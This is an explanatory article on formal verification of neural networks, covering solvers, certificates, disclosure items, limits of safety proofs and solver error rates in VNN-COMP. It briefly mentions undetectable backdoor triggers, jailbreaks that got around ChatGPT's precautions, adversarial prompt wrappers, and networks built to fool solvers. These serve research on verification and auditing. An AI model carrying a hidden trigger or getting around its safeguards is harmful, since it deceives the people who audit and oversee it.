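# Disclosure and third-party verification of safety properties of neural networks

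## What a solver proves about a neural network, and what an outsider needs to see

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. A program called a solver takes the network and a precise statement about it, then tries either to prove the statement for every input it covers or to find an input for which it is false. The statement might be that a network for avoiding mid-air collisions always reports "clear of conflict" when the nearest aircraft is far enough away. Research groups have entered their solvers in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round.

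Often the company that trained the network also runs the solver, and a regulator, auditor, customer or member of the public must then decide how much to trust the result. Disclosure here means whatever the company publishes or hands over about the result, and third-party verification means that somebody else repeats or checks the work. How much can be disclosed or verified depends on what a solver's answer consists of, which a network with two ReLUs can illustrate.

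### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers, each a list of numbers. The first layer holds the input and the last holds the output. The network computes each number in a later layer by multiplying the numbers in the previous layer by fixed factors called weights, adding the results and a constant called the bias, and usually applying a simple non-linear function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. One of the most common non-linear functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so ReLU(b) = max(0, b). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative.

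Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, use a toy network with two inputs, two ReLUs and no biases:

```
b1 = x1 - x2
f1 = ReLU(b1)
b2 = -2 * f1
y  = ReLU(b2)
```

A property links a set of inputs to the outputs allowed on it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call the two halves the precondition and the postcondition: the property holds if every input that meets the first gives an output that meets the second. Take as the input set all pairs with x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1, and as the property that y never lies in [0.25, 0.5]. Then:

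- x1 − x2 is smallest at 2 − 1 = 1 and largest at 3 − (−1) = 4, so b1 lies in [1, 4].
- b1 is positive throughout, so the first ReLU changes nothing and f1 also lies in [1, 4].
- b2 = −2·f1 therefore lies in [−8, −2].
- b2 is negative throughout, so y = 0.

The output is 0 on the whole rectangle of inputs, and 0 lies outside [0.25, 0.5], so the property holds. The rectangle contains infinitely many points, and four lines of arithmetic have dealt with all of them without running the network once. (The toy is tamer than it looks. Since f1 is never negative, b2 is never positive, and y is 0 for any input whatever.)

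A solver checks this property by searching for a counterexample, an input in the rectangle that puts y *inside* [0.25, 0.5]. SAT ("satisfiable") means that such an input exists, and the solver returns it. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds. A reader new to the field can easily misread a table of results by taking SAT as the good outcome. If the forbidden band were [0, 0.5], the result for the same network would be SAT, with the input (2, 0) as one counterexample among many.

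Solvers are most often used to check local robustness, the property that all inputs within a given distance of one input receive the same classification. For an image classifier, this means that changing an image's pixels by less than a set amount does not change the label.

### How solvers reach an answer

A sound solver never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete solver, given enough time, settles every query in its class. A sound but incomplete solver sometimes returns "unknown", which is no evidence for or against the network. Complete solvers run out of time in practice, and a timeout gives an outsider no more evidence than an "unknown".

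One family of methods works by case splitting. Without its ReLUs, a network would be a set of linear equations, and linear programming can quickly determine whether linear equations and bounds have a common solution. Each ReLU becomes linear once it is assumed active or inactive. The solver therefore splits the query in two at a ReLU, adds one assumption to each half, and repeats the process within each half as needed. In the toy network, assuming the first ReLU inactive requires b1 ≤ 0, but b1 is at least 1. With the first active and the second inactive, y is 0, below the forbidden band. With both active, b2 must be at least 0, but b2 = −2·b1 is at most −2. Every branch ends in a contradiction, so the answer is UNSAT. A network with n ReLUs can need up to 2ⁿ branches. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reduced the number by letting the search temporarily violate ReLU constraints,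 repairing them one at a time and splitting only where repair kept failing. They ran the method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 300 ReLUs each. At one input point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a radius of 0.1. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version of Reluplex's successor, Marabou, which keeps the case splitting but uses a newer search procedure within each branch.

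Bound propagation pushes ranges through the layers, as the hand calculation did. The difficulty comes with a ReLU whose input can have either sign. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), encloses such a ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. The lower line is α·b, and any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. Suppose x2 in the toy network may run up to 3, so that b1 ranges from −1 to 4. With α = 1, the lower line allows f1 to drop to −1. It then appears that b2 can reach 2 and that the forbidden band is reachable, so the solver returns "unknown". With α = 0, f1 stays at or above 0 and the proof succeeds. Later versions of CROWN search for good slopes automatically. CROWN bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core,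 but it is incomplete. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed that limit by combining it with case splitting. It builds the active-or-inactive assumptions into the propagated bounds and ran up to a thousand times faster than splitting with linear programming.

The two families now overlap. Marabou runs a CROWN-type analysis at each step of its search by default. α,β-CROWN, the solver built on Wang and colleagues' method, won the competition in 2021 and 2026.

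The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases together) to 138 million. One benchmark, an image classifier with 18 queries, supports the statement in the lecture *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) that the field scales to models with over 100 million parameters. Some of those queries allow only a single pixel to change. In the benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, the two networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their proposers had cut down the layers to make them tractable. The discussion of solvers and their answers below is based on small and medium networks like these.

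### Why an UNSAT result is harder to check

A counterexample is an input, so anyone who can run the network can check it by looking at the output, regardless of how the solver found it or whether the solver has bugs. The competition relies on this because its organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two solvers disree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that claims a violation, and they accept the claim only if the counterexample works when they replay it. Rounding complicates the replay, because two programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same network and input. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version for the replay and required the input to lie exactly within the stated set. If the output meets the conditions of the query only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the solver that submitted the counterexample is not penalised,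 but the counterexample no longer counts against a rival that answered UNSAT.

An UNSAT result gives an outsider no input to run through the network. It means that none of infinitely many inputs violates the property, and by default the solver reports this with a single word. Running the same solver again repeats any bug it has. A different solver can provide a second opinion, but only if it finishes. Solvers do report UNSAT wrongly, and in the competition this comes to light only when another entrant produces a valid counterexample. Isac and colleagues address this with a proof certificate, a file that a much simpler program can use to confirm the result. For the toy network, the certificate records the contradiction in each branch of the case split. Marabou can write such files, though in 2024 only with some of its features switched off.

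Complexity theory partly explains the asymmetry. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Katz and colleagues argued that a solver faces an NP-complete problem when it must decide whether any input satisfies a set of linear conditions on the input and output of a ReLU network. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a known NP-complete puzzle, as a network. 3-SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "q1 or q2 or q3". If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of these expressions over n clauses equals n exactly when every clause holds. A method that answered every network query quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and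 nobody has found a method that does.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found two gaps in this proof. It did not show that a counterexample could always be written down briefly, and its method for forcing real-valued inputs to behave like true and false did not quite work. They repaired both gaps, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, which fits the experience that small networks are manageable.

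For disclosure, it matters that a "yes" answer (SAT) has short evidence, the counterexample, while an UNSAT answer may not. As Isac and colleagues point out, a method that produced short certificates for every UNSAT result would prove that NP equals coNP. Whether they are equal is a major open question, and most theorists expect that they are not. Particular UNSAT results can have small certificates, as the toy network's does, but no one can guarantee them in general.

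### Proofs, test scores and estimates

A company may report that its network classified 99% of a set of test images correctly. That figure can be honest and useful, but it covers only those images. An UNSAT result from a sound solver covers every point in the input set, including the ones an attacker would choose. However, the input set may be tiny. Proving local robustness at one photograph doesn't establish it at any other.

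A statistical estimate gives a probability that the output is safe, assuming inputs are drawn at random from some distribution. Some methods compute guaranteed bounds on that probability instead of estimating it from samples; *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) surveys several. Either way, a small chance of failure can remain, and an adversary does not choose inputs at random.

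Solvers' output does not always distinguish between these kinds of evidence. One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, searches sampled inputs for violations and can return "unsat" when it finds none; its own description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Another, NNV, includes a statistical technique, conformal prediction, that handles larger networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. If a data sheet reports UNSAT without naming the method, a reader therefore cannot tell whether the result is a proof or a well-informed guess.

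### What a usable disclosure contains

The competition's submission rules are nearly a template for what an outsider needs to see, because its organisers have to rerun other people's solvers on other people's networks. A version of the rules adapted for an outsider has seven items.

| Item | What it should settle | For the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Exactly which network, down to each weight | The four equations, or a fingerprint of the file that holds them |
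| Property | Which outputs the network must avoid or produce | y never lies in [0.25, 0.5] |
| Input set | Where the property applies | x1 in [2, 3], x2 in [−1, 1] |
| Solver and version | Which program, which release, which settings | None: worked by hand |
| Arithmetic | Exact numbers, or 32-bit or 64-bit rounding | Exact, by hand |
| Result | SAT, UNSAT, unknown or timeout, for every query tried | UNSAT |
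| Certificate | Evidence that another program can check | One contradiction per branch |

Model identity matters because the network that a solver can handle is not always the one in use. One competition benchmark, drawn from database software, started from a tree of several small networks. Solvers could not handle the switch between them, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network does not establish that the original tree has the same property.

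The property needs a precise format for a similar reason. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties, had no well-defined grammar, and each team's program interpreted it slightly differently. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has one. Arithmetic belongs on the list because many solvers reason as if numbers had unlimited precision, while the deployed network rounds at every step. A success rate means little without the queries behind it. For the vision-transformer benchmark, the proposers had removed the images on which a quick attack succeeded and those for which a simple method could already prove the property. This makes for a good contest, but a company could use the same kind of selection to make its product look better than it is.

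### Who can see what

Few outsiders get all seven items. A regulator with legal powers can usually demand documents, so it may see the property, the result and an account of the method, but it seldom has the network itself. An auditor hired by the company can sometimes work with the network directly, under a confidentiality agreement and on the company's terms. Someone who buys equipment containing a network receives the network too, though perhaps in locked form, while a customer of an online service receives only outputs. The public normally gets a summary. It gets more when a developer publishes the weights, and most from the competition, which puts networks, queries and results in open repositories. Even then, rerunning α,β-CROWN on some queries requires a commercial optimisation package, and PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is closed source.

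Of the seven items, the weights matter most. Without them, a customer of an online service can often test a counterexample by submitting it to the service, but cannot check a certificate for an UNSAT result, because the checker must first compare the certificate with the network's equations.

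## Which safety properties can be stated and proved

A solver can check a property only if someone has written it as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers have written such conditions for robustness, aircraft controllers and some notions of fairness, but not for most of what people mean when they call a chatbot safe. How much an outsider learns from a proof therefore depends on the property it establishes.

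### Families of properties

Local robustness is the easiest property to write down. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give its general form, in which f is the network, x̂ is one fixed input and the bars measure distance:

```
for every x:   if |x - x̂| <= ε   then   |f(x) - f(x̂)| <= δ
```

Whoever writes the property chooses the input radius ε and the tolerated output change δ. For a classifier, the output condition is that the original label keeps the highest score. This formula is convenient because it applies to both tumour scans and road signs, but it does not include the correct label. If the network mislabels the original image, a robustness proof shows that it gives the same wrong label to every image within ε of it.

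Bounds on the output over a region are more meaningful. The ACAS Xu networks, on which Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex, take five measurements of an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and output one of five advisories, which are a weak or strong turn to either side or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for these networks. Property 3 requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A solver's input file expresses this as five intervals and a condition on the output scores. A proof of Property 3 gives a pilot a definite guarantee, but it rules out only one bad answer, so a network that output "strong left" on every input would also satisfy the property.

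Monotonicity means that raising one input never lowers the output:

```
for every x, x':   if x_i <= x'_i and all other inputs are equal,   then   f(x) <= f(x')
```

A lender might want a higher income never to lower an applicant's credit score. Individual fairness, in its simplest version, requires that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex receive the same decision. A network can meet this requirement and still discriminate through an input that correlates with sex, such as occupation.

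Both properties compare two runs of the network, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. A solver can handle them by treating two copies of the network as one network of twice the size. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's property language, could refer to only one network at a time, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that such comparisons needed special tooling. The same limit affected equivalence, the property that two networks give similar outputs on the same input. The database benchmark described earlier would need an equivalence proof to extend a result from the simplified network to the original.

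The last family concerns a controller and its surroundings together. Suppose a one-ReLU network controls the water level h in a tank, in metres. Each minute it adds u = 0.5 × ReLU(6 − h), and users draw off an amount w between 0 and 1. The claim is that a level that starts between 4 and 6 stays there:

- The next level is h + u − w, which for h up to 6 equals 3 + 0.5h − w.
- With h between 4 and 6, the term 3 + 0.5h lies between 5 and 6.
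- Subtracting at most 1 leaves the next level between 4 and 6, and the argument repeats for every later minute.

This proves safety for all time, which a bound on a single output cannot do. The proof also assumes an equation for the tank and a limit on demand, neither of which is part of the network. If users draw off 2 one day, the level can fall from 4 to 3, even though the controller is unchanged and the proof is correct.

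Even without a model of the surroundings, the system has to convert the physical situation into the network's inputs and the network's output into an action. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference this creates between a proof about the network and a claim about the whole system. If a sensor reports feet where the property assumes metres, the proof still holds for the network but doesn't establish the property for the aircraft.

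### Who decides what "safe" means

Someone has to choose the formula to be proved, and a correct proof of a weak formula can mislead a reader who sees only the word "proved". For example, image files commonly store each pixel as a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white, so on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring shades are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. Suppose a solver proves that a network is robust within a radius of 0.003 around an image. The solver must rule out a counterexample among infinitely many points, but the only one of those points that such a file can store is the original image. For these files, the proof establishes no more than running the network once on the original would.

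A radius of 0.01, which Cordeiro and colleagues use in a sample specification for handwritten digits, lets each pixel change by up to two shades. Shifting the digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of a stroke almost white, a change up to a hundred times the radius. A very large radius would be wrong too, because it would allow changes that turn a 3 into an 8, which should change the label. No radius is neutral, so a disclosure needs to state the radius, the reason for choosing it and the scale of the inputs. Whoever makes the disclosure could also select favorable test images.

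The underlying difficulty is that nobody has a precise description of the inputs a network will receive in use. For example, nobody has a formula for "every street scene with a pedestrian in it". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples, which leaves all inputs between those regions uncovered.

Even a well-chosen property can be hard for an outsider to read. The one-line robustness formula above takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB for a small image. The writer must also negate it by hand, because a solver searches for violations, and a mistake in that step results in a proof of a different property. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let the writer state the property in a few lines, link it to a data set and generate the long file automatically. If a company published the short version, a reviewer could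 read the property and challenge it.

Safety properties are even harder to state for conversation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the person and the world that are not in the text. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable stand-in, such as a list of forbidden phrases, may track harm well until a developer trains a model to satisfy it. The model can then avoid the phrases and still give harmful advice, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

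When engineers cannot formally state a safety property for a neural network, one option is to state safety for the whole system that uses it. They may have no formula for "correctly recognises a pedestrian", but they can write one for a car that keeps its distance from everything in its path. The proof then has to include a model of the road.

### The case for proofs about outcomes

In a position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, one of Reluplex's developers, call for proofs of this wider kind for powerful AI systems. A "guaranteed safe" system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a solver that produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of failure. In the tank example, the world model is the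 equation for the water level together with the limit on demand, and the specification is the range from 4 to 6.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. World models range from none, through a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete formal account of what people want. Nearly everything that solvers prove today falls in this middle category of hand-written rules. On the scale for the solver, ordinary testing sits near the bottom, and only the top three of eleven levels count as strong guarantees. The lowest of those three requires a method that can report, after a finite time, how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

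They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss what attackers find. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. A developer could even plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect from outside. They compare the situation with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while later engineers, with better theory, brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

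They also argue that a developer who must supply a world model and a specification has to put its assumptions in writing, where a regulator or the public can dispute them. They add that a proof anyone can check would let parties who distrust each other rely on the same result, as states do when they can verify compliance with a nuclear treaty. Such a disclosure would need to include the world model as an eighth item, in addition to the seven listed earlier, and for most applications it would be the hardest one to review.

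Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only route to controllable AI of human level or above. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore use designs from an AI they do not trust, if each came with a proof and a simple program had checked it. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. In that scheme, a computer runs a program only after checking an accompanying proof that the program obeys a stated policy. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware, so that graphics processors would not run uncertified programs and DNA synthesisers would not run without a proof of safety.

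Under this plan, AI would find the algorithm a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software, and the proofs would mostly be about that software. Tegmark and Omohundro expect people to deploy the software instead of the network, because the insides of language models look "far too messy" for formal proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool extracted a Python program for addition from a trained network, and his group proved the program correct for all numbers. That proof covers only the Python program, so someone who runs the original network would need a separate proof that the two agree.

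### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that flaws in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk. He knows of no engineered system in physical use that comes with a proof of good outcomes, and he takes this as evidence that such proofs are far off.

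Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. The effect of misinformation is no easier to predict, because it depends on where a reader posts it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

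One reader responded that Dickson had attacked the most ambitious version of the idea. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which is a much narrower claim. Their text supports both readings. The difference determines whether the property can be proved, because a solver can work with a list of forbidden sequences but not with "harmful to humans".

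In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones with proof in mind. He added that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience. This also answers an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics changes. Other commenters doubted that complete laws help much. Engineers usually measure a material's behaviour rather than deriving it from particle physics, and they build in a margin for what they cannot model.

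Another commenter gave what seems the clearest account of which properties can feasibly be proved. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server is a different kind of task, because the specification would have to list every way the rest of the world can go wrong. By this standard, Omohundro's stated aim is feasible. He wants to prove that infrastructure withstands attack, for example that a device does not leak its cryptographic keys. He does not claim a proof that an AI system behaves well in general.

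Another objection is that a proof about a world model still leaves open whether the model matches reality. The maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis raises this in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and says he would rather see the effort go into listing threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is about 37% after a thousand steps.

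Dickson's last objection, the most relevant to disclosure, is that a user who receives a proof about an online chatbot cannot tell whether it describes the system that is answering. He concludes that such proofs would need continuous inspection of the developer's hardware and code, which he doubts the leading companies would accept. The proponents' comparison with arms-control treaties partly supports his point, since those treaties also rely on inspectors.

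On present evidence, the objections hold for open-ended claims about physical or social harm. Proponents offer research plans for proving such claims but no worked example. The objections are much weaker against proofs about a component with a precise specification, and Dickson himself expects such proofs to keep improving software.

### Transformers and language models

Language models use the transformer architecture, which is harder for solvers than the networks described so far. Ordinary layers multiply computed values by fixed weights, but a transformer's attention layers also multiply computed values by each other. The resulting product, q·k, is nonlinear, so bound propagation must approximate it with linear bounds.

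If q and k each lie between 0 and 2, then q·k is at most 2q and at most 2k. At q = 2 and k = 0, the true product is 0, the first bound gives 4 and the second gives 0. At q = 0 and k = 2, the two bounds swap values. The smaller bound is always the better one, but the minimum of the two is not linear, and carrying every combination of bounds through the layers takes exponential time. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express the minimum with a ReLU, since the smaller of a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b). They can then apply existing methods for bounding ReLUs.

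They tested this on ten models that label a text as positive or negative. The largest type was TinyBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. They ran 140 queries on each model, and on most of them the method gave tighter results than the best earlier method, though it ran more slowly. The property was local robustness, which means that the label stays the same if the numbers representing chosen words change by less than ε. Such a proof covers a synonym only if its numbers lie within ε of the original word's, and when ε is small, there may be no other word in that range. None of the tested models generates text. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

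For models that do generate text, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's reply to one fixed prompt passes a given check. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree. The program explores the most probable branches first, runs the check on every finished reply, and can stop at any time with valid bounds. Suppose it has found passing replies with a total probability of 0.70 and failing ones with 0.05, and has not explored the remaining 0.25. The true probability of passing then lies between 0.70 and 0.95, whatever the unexplored branches contain.

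They ran it on five models with published weights, from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. These models are far larger than those for which solvers can prove robustness, but the guarantee is of a different kind. It covers one prompt at a time and is relative to the check, which may be a simple text match or a second AI model acting as judge. Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

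The method is also better at proving a prompt risky than proving it safe. If a prompt counts as safe only when at least 99% of replies pass, the prompt in the example above is provably risky, because its upper bound is 95%. To prove a prompt safe, the program would have to find passing replies that make up 99% of the total, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. The main results therefore count risky prompts, and the method certified up to 7.6 times as many as a sampling method with valid bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled adversarial instructions wrapped around a request. They report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such contexts were risky for every model and task, a statistical estimate based on exact bounds. They suggest that developers publish such rates with a model's documentation, where anyone with the weights could recompute them.

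A "certificate" in this literature can be a record of measurements rather than a proof. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produces certificates for three language models of up to 3 billion parameters. The method copies each block of the model into a simpler format, runs the copy on recorded prompts and logs how far its output differs from the original's. Outsiders can rerun the comparison and confirm that they have the same files. One run on GPT-2 small used two prompts and marked every block it tested as certified. Andric states that the certificates summarise measurements on the recorded prompts and guarantee nothing about other inputs. A reader who saw only the word "certificate" in a company's report could easily mistake it for a proof.

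No one has published a proof that a deployed language model never gives harmful advice, that it never leaks private data, or that it never follows an attacker's instructions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of model properties as an unsolved problem, and later work has not changed that for models in public use. At most, a developer could now prove that, for one prompt, one set of weights and one named check, the probability of a bad reply lies between two stated numbers.

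## How often solvers give wrong answers

A solver's soundness is a claim about its method, but the program that implements the method can have bugs and usually calculates with rounded numbers. When a company states that its network was "formally verified", an outsider therefore needs to know how often such programs are wrong. The best evidence comes from the annual competition VNN-COMP and a few studies designed to make solvers fail.

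### How the competition works

The competition can compare solvers because they all read the same files. Each network comes in ONNX, an exchange format that stores its layers and weights, and each property comes in the VNN-LIB format. A query consists of one network, one property and a time limit, often a minute or two. Teams choose their solver's settings and supply scripts that install and run it. The organisers then run every entry on rented machines of equal cost.

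A correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if more than 15 guesses in 16 are right. However, each benchmark adds between 0 and 100 points to the final score, so a solver with a large negative total on one benchmark gets 0 there. In 2026 NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, incurred 86 penalties on a benchmark of sentence classifiers and still finished fourth overall, so a high ranking is only weak evidence that a solver is reliable.

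Under the competition's replay rule, an UNSAT answer earns full points unless someone produces a working counterexample. No one checks the reasoning behind the answer, so the organisers' error counts are lower bounds.

### The 2026 results

The main track had 3,373 queries, on networks of up to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%). PyRAT, in third place, solved 79%, and SuperSimple, a basic solver entered as a baseline, solved 46%.

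Easy queries contributed a lot to the 94%. Nearly a third of all the queries were on the sentence classifiers, which have about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. It solved 62% of the queries on vision transformers and 63% of those on a set of image classifiers trained for robustness. The person who proposed the image classifiers chose their 60 queries to span a range of difficulty. Before choosing them, he ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries from the full test sets, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% timed out overall, and 14% did on the worst of the six networks. These timeout rates are a better guide to what a company could expect with similar networks, because nobody had filtered the queries.

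Ladner and colleagues recorded 1,135 incorrect results in the main track. Agate, a one-person entry, produced 955 of them, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The other twelve solvers produced 180 incorrect results and about 24,000 answers that counted as correct, an error rate below 1%. Five solvers, including PyRAT and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, and α,β-CROWN had one.

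The totals combine two kinds of mistake. An invalid counterexample is a false alarm, which anyone can detect by replaying it. A wrong UNSAT result means the solver reported that a property holds when it doesn't, which is much harder to detect. Agate's 955 errors came from a bug that produced false alarms, so they would have embarrassed a company but not endangered its customers.

Two other results show how easily a wrong UNSAT answer could go unnoticed. SobolBox, whose developer describes its UNSAT answers as unsound, received credit for 204 of them, including nine on a benchmark of image generators where no other solver proved more than eight. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, answered UNSAT on all 200 vision-transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On another benchmark of 200 image queries, ACT had proved 35 and α,β-CROWN 127. ACT may have an unusually good method for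 transformers, or some of its 200 answers may be wrong. We can't tell which from the scores, because the transformer benchmark's proposers had removed most images with counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound solvers. Ladner and colleagues name checkable UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

Queries with known answers give a firmer test. One benchmark encodes 100 3-SAT puzzles, half of which have a solution, as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. Four solvers, including α,β-CROWN, got all 100 right. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) plants 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. Standard attacks do not easily find them, and the test's owner can keep them secret from solver developers. The 2026 competition used a related set of 60 queries on two networks, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Seven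 solvers answered at least one query correctly, but two of them also incurred penalties, eight for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, found none of the planted counterexamples, but it left those queries unanswered instead of making false claims, as an outsider should want when a solver cannot find the answer.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Developers can fix a bug once somebody finds it. Rounding is a deeper problem because it can make the deployed network compute a different function from the one the solver analysed.

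Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. In the 32-bit version, the next number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,217, which the computer cannot store and rounds back down. The result of a sum then depends on the order of its terms:

```
(16,777,216 + 1) - 16,777,216  =  0
(16,777,216 - 16,777,216) + 1  =  1
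```

In 64-bit arithmetic both lines give 1. A network computes long sums of this kind in every layer, and a graphics processor splits them among many small units. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and can vary between runs.

A careful solver allows for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so its interval always contains the exact, real-number value. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that the interval may not contain the value that the deployed network outputs. In the example of the two sums above, a solver that adds in the second order gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers, but a device that adds in the first order outputs 0. If the solver also used the first order, its intermediate interval would run from 16,777,216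 to 16,777,218 and its final one from 0 to 2, which covers both outputs.

To be safe, a solver would need to know the order in which the device adds numbers, or find the worst possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general, and they show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, can miss it. More precise arithmetic in the solver does not help, because it only gives a more accurate description of an idealized network, not the one the device runs.

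The competition encountered the same problem in 2025, when the organisers replayed counterexamples on different hardware and sometimes got different outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that they scored everything twice. The main track had 62 incorrect results with no tolerance, and 495 when a counterexample could miss the required output by up to one millionth. The 433 additional errors were all UNSAT answers that had earned points without the tolerance. SobolBox gave 382 of them, and four other solvers also gave some. Only α,β-CROWN and one other solver had no errors under either rule.

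Neither count is definitive, because the strict rule can reject a counterexample that worked on the solver's own machine, and the tolerant rule can accept one against a property that holds by less than a millionth. The 2026 rules, described earlier, are a compromise between the two. A company could reduce some of this doubt by publishing the margin by which a property holds, since an UNSAT result alone does not show whether that margin is 0.1 or a billionth. Small rounding differences will not matter if a score provably stays 0.1 away from the forbidden range.

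### Studies designed to make solvers fail

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that contradicted a complete solver's claims that a trained network was robust around certain inputs. Their results showed that rounding can invalidate a proof even when nobody designed the network to mislead the solver. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete solver to give wrong results.

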